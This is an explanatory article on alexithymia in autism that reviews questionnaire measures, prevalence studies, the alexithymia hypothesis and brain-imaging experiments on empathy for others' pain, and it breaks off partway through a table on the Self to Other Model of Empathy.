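# Alexithymia, Autism and the Difference Between Recognising and Sharing Emotions

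## What alexithymia, autism and the two kinds of empathy are

Alexithymia is a personality trait. People with high levels of it find it hard to identify and describe their own feelings, and they tend to focus on external events. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication. About half of the autistic adults who take the standard alexithymia questionnaire score high on it. Since 2008, some psychologists have argued that alexithymia, not autism, accounts for the reduced empathy that clinicians often report in autistic people. Their argument depends on distinguishing between knowing what another person feels and feeling it too, both of which are commonly called empathy.

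### Alexithymia and the Toronto scale

The psychiatrists John Nemiah and Peter Sifneos described alexithymia in the early 1970s in patients with psychosomatic illness (bodily complaints with a suspected emotional cause). The word comes from Greek and means roughly "without words for emotions". These patients might call themselves anxious or unhappy, but they had little to add when a doctor asked for more. *Mixed emotions* (Bird and Cook, 2013) gives the example of people who know they are having an emotion but cannot tell whether it is sadness, anger or fear. Alexithymia is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and *Improving the measurement of alexithymia in autistic adults* (Williams and Gotham, 2021) treats it as a dimension of personality on which everyone falls somewhere.

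Most researchers measure alexithymia with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, or TAS-20. Respondents rate each statement about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 20 to 100. Seven statements concern difficulty identifying feelings, such as not knowing which emotion one is feeling when upset. Five concern difficulty describing feelings; the review *Memory for emotional information and alexithymia* quotes "I find it difficult to describe how I feel about people". The other eight concern externally oriented thinking, such as preferring to talk with people about their daily activities rather than their feelings. The original clinical description also included a poor fantasy life, but the scale's developers dropped the items on it because they fitted badly with the rest.

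By convention, a total of 61 or more counts as high alexithymia, and 52 to 60 as possible alexithymia. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 60, just below the cut-off for high alexithymia. Williams and Gotham call this cut-off theoretically questionable because the statistical evidence suggests a continuum with no natural break. Phrases like "people with alexithymia" are therefore shorthand for people towards the high end of the scale.

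It is odd to ask people who cannot read their own feelings to report on that inability, and Bird and Cook suspect that the most severely affected respondents understate it. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) describes an experiment by Gaigg, Cornell and Bird that offers some reassurance. Participants reported how aroused they felt while the experimenters recorded their skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal. Those whose reports matched their skin conductance less closely tended to score higher on the questionnaire.

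A more serious doubt is whether the TAS-20 partly measures unhappiness. Huggins, Donnan and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, note that scores vary with people's general mental health. Williams and Gotham add that TAS-20 scores correlate quite strongly with neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotion, while scores from alexithymia interviews do not. This matters for autism research because, among their 743 autistic participants, 59% reported a current depressive disorder and 72% a current anxiety disorder.

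### Autism and the meanings of empathy

Autism is a lifelong neurodevelopmental condition whose core traits are restricted, repetitive behaviour and difficulties with social communication. *Alexithymia in autism*, a study of how alexithymia relates to anxiety, depression and social difficulties, puts the prevalence of autism at about 1.9%. Problems with emotion are not core traits, but Bird and Cook note that clinicians have associated them with autism since Leo Kanner and Hans Asperger reported the first cases in the 1940s, and have treated a lack of empathy as a marker of the condition.

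What counts as a lack of empathy depends on what the word means, and its meaning is unusually unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". A century later, Batson's *These Things Called Empathy* listed eight different phenomena that researchers call empathy. An example helps to separate the ones that matter here. Suppose a friend describes her father's death after a long illness, and she mainly feels relief as she talks.

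Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. The term covers several abilities, and the most important one in experiments is emotion identification, which is how accurately a listener judges someone's emotional state from their face, voice, story or situation. If a woman feels relieved after her father's death, a listener who thinks she is grieving has misidentified her emotion. Theory of mind, also called mentalising, is the ability to infer beliefs, intentions and other mental states, such as the woman's belief that her brother blames her for the choice of hospital. It can also help with identifying emotions, because a listener who understands what she thought of her father's last months is more likely to recognise her relief.

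Affective empathy is the degree to which a friend's emotional state brings about a matching state in the listener. Affect sharing is the degree to which the listener's state matches the one the listener attributes to her, whether or not that attribution is right. Santiesteban and Bird (2020), in *Individuals with Autism Share Others' Emotions*, take this distinction from earlier work by Coll and colleagues and acknowledge how far it departs from the ordinary idea of empathy. A listener who misreads the friend can feel the opposite of what she feels and still count as sharing affect normally. The distinction separates listeners who don't feel as she does because they misread her from those who read her correctly but remain unmoved.

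| Listener takes her to feel | Listener feels | Emotion identification | Affective empathy | Affect sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relief | relief | high | high | high |
| relief | little or nothing | high | low | low |
| grief | grief | low | low | high |
| grief | little or nothing | low | low | low |

Two other reactions are easy to mistake for shared feeling. Empathic concern is caring about her welfare, which Batson calls feeling *for* her. It does not require feeling *as* she does. A listener may want very much to help with the funeral while feeling neither relief nor grief. Personal distress is the listener's own discomfort at the subject, the kind that makes people look for a way to end the conversation.

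*Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (Bird, Silani and colleagues, 2010) defines empathy more strictly, requiring that a person who shares a feeling also realises it belongs to someone else. Without that realisation, the person has only caught the emotion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. Bird and Cook leave this condition aside and use "empathy" to mean only the step from recognising another person's state to experiencing it oneself.

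Questionnaires do not always measure these components separately. *Individual differences in brain structure and self-reported empathy in children* used a questionnaire for adolescents that has separate items for cognitive empathy ("I can easily tell how others are feeling"), affect sharing ("when a friend is angry, I feel angry too") and empathic concern. But the most prominent adult questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, covers empathic concern, perspective taking and personal distress and, as *Heartfelt empathy* notes, has no scale for affect sharing. The Empathy Quotient, another common choice in autism research, mixes taking another's perspective with sharing their feelings, so a low total could reflect difficulty with either.

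These definitions allow for a person who knows exactly what a friend feels but feels none of it. Such a person need not be alexithymic or autistic. Valdespino, Antezana and colleagues (2017) point out in *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* that alexithymia concerns one's own feelings, while empathy concerns other people's. Experiments have to establish whether the two are linked. Bird, Silani and colleagues observe that an alexithymic person might react normally to another's emotion but fail to report the reaction because they can't identify it. On a questionnaire, that person would look the same as someone who had no reaction.

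### How often the two occur together

Kinnaird and colleagues pooled nine studies that counted how many participants reached the TAS-20 cut-off. The weighted averages were 49.93% for autistic participants and 4.89% for non-autistic participants. Individual studies ranged from 33% to 63% in the autistic groups and from 0% to 20% in the comparison groups. When the reviewers compared the groups within each study and combined the ratios, autistic participants were 6.5 times as likely to reach the cut-off (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.9).

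Other counts also find alexithymia more common in autistic people, but they differ on how much more. Huggins and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that 41.0% of 497 autistic and 4.9% of 508 non-autistic participants scored 61 or above. Williams and Gotham used much larger single samples and found rates of 54.5% among 743 autistic adults and 17.1% among 721 adults from the general population. The 17.1% is about three and a half times the 4.9% in the two pooled analyses. It is partly an estimate, because the comparison group had answered only 16 of the 20 items, but small studies may also recruit unusually healthy controls. Bird and Cook use 10% for the general population, and the usual estimates are roughly 5 to 10%. A 2026 review, *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*, still takes its main figures from Kinnaird and colleagues.

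These numbers describe only some autistic people, because most of the studies recruited adults without intellectual disability or language difficulties, who could complete a questionnaire. Huggins and colleagues pooled four studies of children aged 12 and under, and found that autistic and non-autistic children rated their awareness of their own emotions about equally. A gap appeared in the early teens and was wider in each older age group. Parents did report a difference in younger children, so the children may have overrated themselves. If the gap does first appear in the teens, that suggests alexithymia is not built into autism. Huggins and colleagues propose that it may develop alongside the isolation and poor mental health that many autistic people experience in adolescence.

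In a population of 10,000 with an autism rate of 1.9%, 190 people would be autistic, and about half of them, or 95, would have high alexithymia. If 4.89% of the other 9,810 people also had high alexithymia, that would add about 480 people. Only about one in six people with high alexithymia would therefore be autistic.

### Why the overlap can mislead

On a hypothetical test of emotion identification, people without alexithymia average 80 points and people with it average 60, while autism has no effect on the score. If half of an autistic group and 5% of a comparison group have alexithymia, the autistic group will average 70 and the comparison group 79. A researcher who didn't measure alexithymia would see the nine-point gap and probably conclude that autism impairs emotion recognition.

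This false effect equals the true effect of alexithymia multiplied by the difference in the proportion of alexithymic people between the two groups, so it depends on who volunteers. Here it is 20 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 9. The table applies the same imaginary test to proportions that researchers have found, and then to a pair of matched groups.

| Groups | Alexithymic, autistic group | Alexithymic, comparison group | Average scores | Gap |
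|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird and colleagues, pooled | 50% | 5% | 70 and 79 | 9 |
| The study with the highest autistic share | 63% | 0% | 67.4 and 80 | 12.6 |
| The study with the lowest autistic share | 33% | 7% | 73.3 and 78.7 | 5.3 |
| Williams and Gotham | 54.5% | 17.1% | 69.1 and 76.6 | 7.5 |
| Matched for alexithymia | 50% | 50% | 70 and 70 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce much of this spread. Many studies test around 20 autistic people. If half of all autistic people have alexithymia, a random group of 20 will include between 6 and 14 people with it about 96% of the time. If 5% of the comparison group have alexithymia, the false gap would then range from 5 to 13 points. With so few participants, the smaller gaps would often fail to reach statistical significance, and studies would publish many contradictory results.

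Matching groups on alexithymia removes any difference in empathy that is due to alexithymia and keeps any that is due to autism itself. If autism itself lowered empathy scores by five points, the matched groups would still differ by five. Researchers who cannot match their groups can estimate the same thing statistically, provided that both groups include people with high and low alexithymia scores. Neither method explains why autistic people have more alexithymia. If something about being autistic causes it, then autism still affects empathy indirectly. Also, to the extent that the TAS-20 picks up depression and anxiety, groups matched on it are partly matched on distress. Of the 15 studies in the full review by Kinnaird and colleagues, only one adjusted its comparison of TAS-20 scores for depression and anxiety, and the difference between its groups shrank but remained.

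### The alexithymia hypothesis

In 2013, Bird and Cook set out to explain why some experiments had found autistic people worse at recognising emotional faces and voices, or less empathic by their own account, while many others had found no difference. They proposed that where autistic people do show emotional difficulties, the cause is the alexithymia that often accompanies autism. Under this "alexithymia hypothesis", autism itself plays no part in the emotional difficulties, though it still accounts for social ones.

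If the alexithymia hypothesis is true, autistic and non-autistic groups matched for alexithymia should be equally good at recognising emotions from expressions and at sharing them. Emotional impairment should appear in non-autistic people with high alexithymia but not in autistic people with low alexithymia. Within each group, difficulties should increase with alexithymia scores, not with the severity of autistic traits. Bird, Silani and colleagues had already tested the prediction about sharing by scanning people's brains while someone close to them experienced pain.

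Santiesteban and Bird qualify the prediction about recognition, drawing on a later model by Bird and Viding in which autism does bring difficulty with theory of mind. An autistic listener with low alexithymia should therefore read the bereaved friend's face and voice as well as anyone, but might miss her relief if the only clue to it was her belief about her father's suffering. Once the listener has decided what her friend feels, whether she comes to feel it too should depend only on her alexithymia.

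Bird and Cook expect alexithymic people to be worse at both recognising and sharing emotions, rather than only at sharing them, and they expect autism without alexithymia to impair neither. Smith proposed a rival account in 2009, the empathy imbalance hypothesis. Contrary to the popular picture of autism, it holds that autistic people have trouble identifying what others feel but share it to excess. A friend's grief, for example, would overwhelm an autistic listener, who would then withdraw in personal distress and look cold. Studies could test the two accounts by comparing autistic and non-autistic groups matched for alexithymia. Smith would expect the autistic group to share more emotion than the comparison group, while Bird and Cook would expect no difference.

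## Brain responses to another person's pain in alexithymia and autism

A questionnaire cannot distinguish people who share no feeling from people who share it without noticing. Brain scans might, because they don't depend on what participants can report. Most of the relevant experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Researchers have focused mostly on the anterior insula, a region of the cortex that is active both when people feel pain or emotion and when they witness it in others. If alexithymia weakens affect sharing, people with high TAS-20 scores should show a weaker response there to someone else's pain, and autism by itself should make no difference.

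### Attending to one's own feelings

The alexithymia hypothesis grew out of an experiment on people's own emotions, which Giorgia Silani, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues published in 2008 as *Levels of emotional awareness and autism*. Chi (2008) describes the experiment in *Experts quibble over brain regions involved in emotion and empathy*. Fifteen people with high-functioning autism or Asperger syndrome and 15 others of similar age looked at photographs of unpleasant, neutral and pleasant objects in the scanner. They thought about how each picture made them feel and rated the reaction. In both groups, participants with higher alexithymia scores tended to have less activity in the anterior insula. Autistic participants without alexithymia had normal activity there.

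The autistic participants did have less activity than the other group in medial prefrontal, temporal and precuneus areas, which researchers associate with working out other people's mental states. Uta Frith, who led the work, told Chi that this was the difference between the groups. However, Michael Lombardo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, said that his own scans of autistic people thinking about their feelings pointed to the superior temporal gyrus, not the insula.

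The only evidence about empathy in the 2008 experiment came from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a self-report questionnaire. People with more alexithymia and less insula activity scored lower on it, but perhaps only because they failed to notice their reactions to others. Bird and colleagues also saw that the experiment did not show whether autistic people without alexithymia might have reduced empathy for some other reason. They therefore needed a measure of empathy that did not rely on self-report, and a sample in which alexithymia varied as widely among non-autistic people as among autistic people.

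### Watching a partner receive shocks

High alexithymia is uncommon outside autism, so Bird and colleagues gave the TAS-20 to a larger pool of volunteers and selected participants from it. They chose 18 autistic men, whose scores ranged from 37 to 80, and 18 non-autistic men, whose scores ranged from 27 to 72. The groups were similar in age (about 35 on average) and IQ, but only loosely matched on alexithymia. The autistic men averaged 57.2 and the non-autistic men 50.3. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but it was about half a standard deviation, so the experimenters also had to adjust for TAS-20 scores when they compared the groups.

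Most of the men brought someone close to them. Ten of the non-autistic men brought a romantic partner, while five of the autistic men brought a partner and nine brought a relative. Three autistic men and one non-autistic man had nobody to bring and took part with a researcher they had come to know during earlier testing. Since people may respond more to a lover's pain than to an acquaintance's, these differences could have made the autistic men look less empathic than they were. However, the groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how close the relationships were, and including its scores in the analysis did not change the results.

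The participant lay in the scanner with an electrode on his left hand, and his partner sat beside it with an electrode on the back of the right hand. A mirror let the participant see both hands but nothing else of his partner. A coloured arrow on a screen showed who would receive the next shock, with a dark arrow for a painful shock and a pale one for a painless shock. The experimenters had set the shock strengths for each person. After 3.5 seconds a circle marked the start of the shock. Two seconds later the participant used a cursor to rate how unpleasant or pleasant he had found it, from −10 to +10, on a scale that his partner could not see. Only the partner received shocks in the first session, and only the participant did in the second.

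The experiment used arrows so that participants didn't have to read faces. Many experiments on empathy use photographs of suffering people, but autistic people tend to look less at the eyes and may have trouble reading expressions. If they respond weakly to a photograph, they may have missed the pain in it. The arrows gave every participant the same information, so a weak response is more likely to reflect a problem with affect sharing than with emotion identification.

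Bird and colleagues measured empathy as insula activity when the partner faced a painful shock minus activity when the shock was painless. They had chosen the exact spot beforehand by reanalysing two earlier experiments with non-autistic men to find where the brain responded both to a man's own pain and to another person's. The spot was in the left anterior insula and measured 108 cubic millimetres, or four of the small cubes into which they divided the brain image. Choosing it in advance matters because a brain image contains tens of thousands of these cubes, and anyone who searches them all for correlations with questionnaire scores will find some by chance.

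### Alexithymia, diagnosis and the insula

The men with higher TAS-20 scores had weaker insula responses to their partners' pain. The correlation was −0.506 in the autistic group and −0.536 in the non-autistic group, so differences in alexithymia could account for a little over a quarter of the variation in each group.

Bird and colleagues then compared the lines that best fitted the autistic and non-autistic men's data. The lines did not differ significantly in slope (p = 0.46) or height (p = 0.37), and the two correlations did not differ significantly in strength (p = 0.55). Different slopes would have meant that alexithymia mattered more in one group, and parallel lines at different heights that one group responded less at every level of alexithymia.

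The last of the three analyses compared the groups directly after adjusting for TAS-20 scores. The difference was smaller than ordinary variation between individuals would typically produce. A search of the rest of the brain found only one area, in the visual cortex, where the non-autistic men responded more to their partners' pain. There was also no sign of the excessive sharing that Smith's empathy imbalance hypothesis predicts for autistic people.

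Men with high alexithymia nevertheless rated their partners' shocks just as unpleasant as other men did. The correlations between these ratings and TAS-20 scores were −0.055 in the autistic group and 0.153 in the non-autistic group. The 2008 experiment had produced the same mismatch between ratings and brain activity. Bird and colleagues speculate that alexithymic people answer such simple questions with a rule, perhaps one based on what is socially desirable. A man who sees a dark arrow knows that his partner is in pain and knows what a decent person would say. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for reduced sharing comes entirely from the insula, and so depends on whether activity there shows shared feeling.

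The groups did differ in their ratings of a partner's painless shocks, which the autistic men rated at −1.2 and the non-autistic men at +2.1. Both groups found a partner's painful shocks about equally unpleasant (−4.6 for the autistic men and −5.5 for the others), so the autistic men's ratings of painful and painless shocks were only 3.4 points apart, against 7.6 for the non-autistic men. This smaller gap could be a sign of weaker empathy. However, the autistic men also had a smaller gap when rating shocks to themselves (4.8 points against 7.9), so they may just have used the scale differently or been less inclined to call a mild tingle pleasant.

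### What 36 men can establish

With so few people, a correlation is an imprecise estimate. The standard way to calculate its confidence interval is to convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical, using z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For the autistic men, r = −0.506 gives z = −0.557. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which for 18 men is 1/√15, or 0.258. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for z of −1.063 to −0.051, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval for r of about −0.79 to −0.05. Across this interval, alexithymia explains anywhere from almost none to more than 60% of the variation in the autistic men's insula responses.

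The non-autistic men's correlation has much the same interval, from −0.80 to −0.09. Because the two groups' results are similar, it is reasonable to combine them, which gives a correlation of −0.52 with an interval from −0.73 to −0.22. These data support a link between alexithymia and the insula response fairly well, but its strength is uncertain.

These results give much weaker support to the claim that autism makes no difference. If autism by itself lowered the insula response by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 18 people per group would detect the effect only about 30% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Adjusting for alexithymia removes about a quarter of the unexplained variation, which raises the chance to about 37%. For an 80% chance, the experimenters would have needed about 50 men per group with the adjustment, or 64 without it.

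The effect of alexithymia was easier to detect because it was larger. If the combined correlation is right, the more alexithymic half of the 36 men would respond about 0.9 standard deviations less than the other half. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an autism effect that large, but would usually have missed an effect half that size. Even if the adjusted group averages had been identical, the 95% interval for the difference between them would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations either side of zero. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of autism on this response unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one, despite the words "but not autism" in the paper's title.

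The same caution applies to comparing the two correlations. They were almost equal, but the data are compatible with true values as different as −0.25 and −0.70.

Bird and colleagues also worried that adjusting for alexithymia could hide an effect of autism, because high alexithymia might be a sign of severe autism. They had assessed the autistic men with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which an examiner scores a person's social interaction and communication during a structured meeting. All 18 men had a clinical diagnosis, but five fell below the cut-off on at least one of the schedule's two parts. ADOS scores were unrelated to either the insula response or alexithymia (p > 0.4 for every correlation). The correlation between ADOS totals and TAS-20 scores, calculated from the individual scores printed in the paper, is almost exactly zero. So in this sample, alexithymia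 was not a proxy for the severity of autism as the ADOS measures it. A broader objection is that groups matched for alexithymia are unlike autistic and non-autistic people in general. Bird and colleagues acknowledge this, and would expect a typical autistic sample to show a weaker insula response because more of its members have alexithymia.

### Autistic people watching strangers in pain

Other researchers have compared how autistic and non-autistic people respond to strangers' pain, usually using pictures of injured hands and feet. In *Influence of anxiety and alexithymia on brain activations*, Lassalle, Zürcher and colleagues (2018) review four such experiments, by Fan, Gu, Hadjikhani, Krach and their respective colleagues, before reporting their own. The results of these experiments are inconsistent.

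| Experiment | What participants saw | Insula response of the autistic group | Alexithymia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2014 | injured body parts | weaker | measured; unrelated to the insula in the autistic group |
| Hadjikhani and colleagues, 2014 | faces of people in pain | no difference | not reported |
| Gu and colleagues, 2015 | hands and feet in painful situations | stronger | not reported |
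| Krach and colleagues, 2015 | hands and feet in painful situations | no difference | not reported |
| Lassalle and colleagues | hands and feet in painful or disgusting situations | no difference | measured; higher scores went with a weaker response |

Lassalle and colleagues suggest that the groups in these experiments may have differed in how many people with alexithymia they contained. This could explain why some researchers found a weaker response in autistic people and others found no difference. It explains less well why Gu and colleagues found a stronger response. Their autistic group would have needed less alexithymia than their comparison group, which is unlikely because alexithymia is much more common in autistic people, or the result would have to be due to chance. *Interoception in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, a 2025 review and meta-analysis, adds that the autistic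 participants who had this stronger insula response also sweated more, as measured by skin conductance, but were worse at telling painful from painless situations. Smith's hypothesis predicts a similar combination of strong arousal and poor identification.

In the experiment by Krach and colleagues, both groups responded strongly to injured hands, and *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders* notes that their pupils, another sign of bodily arousal, widened equally. But the autistic group had a reduced brain response to what the experimenters called social pain, such as another person's embarrassment. To see that someone ought to be embarrassed, an observer generally has to work out what other people think of that person. A difficulty with theory of mind could therefore reduce the response to embarrassment without affecting the response to a cut finger, which would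 be consistent with Santiesteban and Bird's version of the hypothesis.

Most of these experiments tested few women. *Empathy in Females With Autism Spectrum Disorder* compared nine autistic and eight non-autistic female participants and found that both groups rated a person's physical pain similarly and showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, another area that responds to pain. Only the non-autistic group also showed statistically significant activity in the insula. This is weak evidence of a difference, because with groups this small, a response can easily reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in the other even when the true responses are the same.

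### Alexithymia or anxiety

Lassalle and colleagues tested whether alexithymia could explain a weaker response in autistic people, and also measured anxiety. They analysed scans of 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic people aged 15 to 43, without matching the groups for alexithymia. Participants watched one-second clips of a stranger's hand or foot. A ball or pen touched it in the neutral clips, a knife or syringe wounded it in the painful ones, and a creature such as a spider or an earthworm landed on it in the disgusting ones. Participants then pressed a button to classify the clip as neutral, painful or disgusting.

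The autistic participants chose the right label 78% of the time and the other participants 88%. The autistic participants also had a weaker response in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area towards the front of the brain that is active both when people make a movement and when they watch one. Both differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for alexithymia, as the alexithymia hypothesis predicts, but they disappeared just as completely when the researchers adjusted for anxiety instead.

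To separate these influences, Lassalle and colleagues calculated the share of variation in each brain area's response that only one trait could explain. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the only region selected in advance where the groups differed, this share was 12% for anxiety and only 0.1% each for alexithymia and self-reported autistic traits. The evidence for an influence of anxiety in this region was therefore much stronger than the evidence for alexithymia.

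Their results for the anterior insula are closer to those of Bird and colleagues. Across all participants, higher TAS-20 scores went with a weaker response to the painful clips (a correlation of −0.37). Alexithymia and anxiety together explained 20% of the variation in this response. Alexithymia alone accounted for five of those percentage points and anxiety alone for three, while the other 12 could not be attributed to one rather than the other. This partly supports a criticism of the 2008 experiment that Richard Lane, a psychiatrist who developed a rival measure of emotional awareness, had made to Chi. Lane said that people with high TAS-20 scores also tend to report depression and anxiety, and that researchers should remove those influences statistically before linking alexithymia to brain activity.

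Some findings may also be due to chance. Lassalle and colleagues planned 80 correlations, pairing ten brain regions with four questionnaires or assessments for both painful and disgusting clips. Eleven reached the 5% level, all for painful clips, when chance alone would produce about four. Some of the eleven are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

Among Lassalle's 19 autistic participants, those with higher ADOS scores, which indicate more severe autism, had weaker responses in the anterior insula (a correlation of −0.47). Bird and colleagues found no such relationship among their 18. With samples this small, a modest correlation can easily appear in one study and not in another, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, autism might have some effect on the insula response that alexithymia does not account for.

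### Alexithymia without autism

The alexithymia hypothesis also predicts weaker responses in alexithymic people who are not autistic. Yoshiya Moriguchi and colleagues had tested something close to this in 2007, before Bird's experiment. They showed pictures of hands and feet in painful situations to people with high and low alexithymia, who judged how much pain the person in the picture would feel. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* reports that the alexithymic group had less activity in several areas, including the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate. In the insula, however, the difference went the other way. Moriguchi and Komaki (2013), in *Neuroimaging studies of alexithymia*, report that both its anterior and posterior parts were more active in people with high alexithymia. (Chi's article had said in 2008 that Moriguchi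 found no difference in the anterior insula.)

When Chi asked about the conflict with Silani's results, Moriguchi pointed out that his participants had thought about other people's feelings, while Silani's had thought about their own. But two years later, Bird and colleagues found a weaker insula response to other people's pain, so this difference could not fully explain the conflict.

Kano and Fukudo (2013), in *The alexithymic brain*, proposed that alexithymic people's response to another person's pain depends on how concrete the pain is. In an earlier experiment, Kano and colleagues inflated a balloon inside volunteers' colons, and the more alexithymic volunteers reported more pain and had a stronger response in the insula. Kano and Fukudo think that alexithymic people feel pain intensely at a basic bodily level, and that a picture of a wound is enough to trigger this. The arrow in Bird's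 experiment showed no wound, so participants had to imagine their partner's pain, a more abstract step that Kano and Fukudo think alexithymic people find hard.

This would reconcile the two findings, but it does not fit the later experiment by Lassalle and colleagues. Their clips showed knives and syringes going into skin, but the more alexithymic viewers had weaker responses in the anterior insula. Kano and Fukudo's account could still be correct if only the posterior insula responds strongly to pictured pain, but Moriguchi and Komaki report a stronger response in the anterior insula too.

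Moriguchi and Komaki suspect that the TAS-20 is part of the problem. Someone who pays anxious attention to every bodily sensation, or who judges themselves strictly, might score as high as someone who hardly notices their feelings. They call the anxious pattern "physical neuroticism" and doubt whether it should count as alexithymia. If one laboratory recruited many such people and another recruited few, the same TAS-20 score could accompany a strong insula response in one and a weak response in the other. They recommend using observer ratings alongside the questionnaire.

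For *No Words for Feelings?*, Alkan Härtwig, Aust and colleagues (2020) advertised on public transport in Berlin and chose 24 people with high TAS-20 scores (65 on average) and 26 with low scores (38 on average), excluding anyone with a past or present mental disorder. Partners or close relatives of most participants also filled in a questionnaire, and their answers also described the high scorers as more alexithymic. In the scanner, participants saw 40 photographs of people showing negative emotions. In each block, they either chose a word for the person's emotion, rated their concern for the person, rated how strongly the picture aroused them, or judged the person's sex or age.

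The alexithymic participants named the emotions as well as the others did, but they reported less concern and less arousal. Their skin conductance was also lower when they were judging their own arousal, although an electrode error left usable recordings from only nine of them and 13 of the comparison group. All these differences held after adjustment for anxiety, and all but the difference in skin conductance held after adjustment for depression. So Lane's objection does not explain all the differences between people with high and low TAS-20 scores.

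The experimenters searched the whole brain and were surprised to find no area where the alexithymic group responded less. When participants considered their concern for the person, the alexithymic group had more activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to regulate emotion, and in the left orbitofrontal cortex. Alkan Härtwig and colleagues suggest that alexithymic people compensate with extra mental effort, and that this is enough for naming an emotion but not for feeling concern. They also suggest that the prefrontal activity may dampen emotional responses deeper in the brain, but they did not test this link.

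The two experiments measured different things, so this result is not a clear failure to replicate Bird's. Bird and colleagues subtracted the response to painless shocks from the response to painful ones. Alkan Härtwig and colleagues subtracted the response when participants judged a person's sex or age from the response when they judged their own concern. Participants saw an unhappy face in both conditions. If the insula responds automatically to the sight of suffering, the subtraction would have removed most of that response, along with any difference between the groups. The question about concern also measures empathic concern, not affect sharing.

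### How the evidence has fared since

Reviewers have tended to judge the imaging evidence more favourably than its inconsistencies warrant. In *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*, Raman, Ringold and colleagues (2023) write that behavioural studies of the alexithymia hypothesis conflict, while the imaging seems to support it. For the imaging, they cite the experiments by Bird and Lassalle, which together analysed scans of only 37 autistic people. The two experiments agree on the link between alexithymia and the anterior insula but not on the role of autism severity. The 2026 review *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations* calls the scans of people looking at emotional faces compelling evidence for the hypothesis, but describes brain research on alexithymia in autism as preliminary.

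More recent work has used larger groups. Flasbeck, Enzi and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced activation in empathy core regions during observation of social interactions*, scanned 50 women with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships, and 55 healthy participants. They also measured alexithymia. The patients rated other people's psychological pain as more intense than the healthy participants did, yet had less activity in brain regions associated with empathy. The ratings and scans did not match in Bird's experiment either. An experiment of this size with autistic participants would have a reasonable chance of detecting the half-standard-deviation effect that an experiment with 18 men per group would usually miss.

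## How feeling one's own emotions might support sharing another's

Alexithymia is a difficulty with one's own feelings, but it might also weaken the response to someone else's pain, possibly because the brain uses the same systems for both. If people represent a friend's fear with the systems that represent their own, a fault in those systems should affect empathy too. Tania Singer, Claus Lamm, Frédérique de Vignemont and other researchers developed this shared-network account in the 2000s, and the alexithymia hypothesis depends on some version of it.

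### One network for two people's feelings

The account draws on the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (Bufalari and Ionta, 2013) describes how researchers extended the idea from actions to emotions, touch and pain. Singer and colleagues published the best-known experiment on pain in 2004, and Bird and colleagues later adapted it to study alexithymia. Singer's team scanned women while either they or their partners, who were in the same room, received painful shocks. *The anatomy of empathy* (Lockwood, 2016) recounts that the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. The somatosensory cortex, which registers where a sensation is and how strong it is, responded more to the women's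 own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not its physical details.

The observer's attitude to the sufferer also matters. Bufalari and Ionta cite experiments in which the insula and cingulate responded less when the person in pain had behaved unfairly, or when the observer was an acupuncturist, who sees needles go into people every day. In another experiment, football fans whose insula was more active while a fellow fan was in pain were more willing to make a sacrifice to reduce that pain. Shared feeling would explain these results, but so would paying more attention to people one cares about.

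Applying the account to alexithymia requires a further step, because people who can't name their feelings may still have them. Valdespino and colleagues distinguish "cognitive" alexithymia, difficulty identifying emotions and putting them into words, from "affective" alexithymia, low awareness of emotional arousal. The TAS-20 doesn't separate the two and mostly measures the first. If someone with a high score has intact feelings, a shared network should reproduce a friend's grief in them as strongly as in anyone else.

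Valdespino and colleagues propose that empathy depends on introspection. The observer imagines being in the other person's position, generates the feeling that would follow, and then looks inward to identify it. Alexithymia would disrupt the last step. However, someone who fails only at that step still has the matching feeling but can't identify it, so their affect sharing is normal. The theory can therefore explain a weaker insula response only if insula activity reflects awareness of a feeling as well as the feeling itself.

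Empathy in the stricter sense requires knowing whose feeling it is as well as sharing it. *A Social-Neuroscience Perspective on Empathy* treats the ability to distinguish self from other as equally necessary. A full account therefore has to explain how the observer works out the other person's emotion, how that produces a feeling in the observer, and how the observer attributes the feeling to the right person.

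### The Self to Other Model of Empathy

Bird and Essi Viding proposed such an account, the Self to Other Model of Empathy, in 2014. Bird (2025) explains the thinking behind it in *The enduring importance of the “fine cuts” approach to psychology*, arguing that a psychological model should specify its components, how they interact and what information each one needs, so that experiments can prove it wrong. The Self to Other Model has five main parts.

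| Part | What comes in | What goes out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of emotional cues | faces, voices, posture | a type of emotion, such as fear | the observer misses or confuses expressions |
| Situation understanding system | what has happened to the person | the emotion that such events usually cause | the observer is lost when the person shows no emotion |
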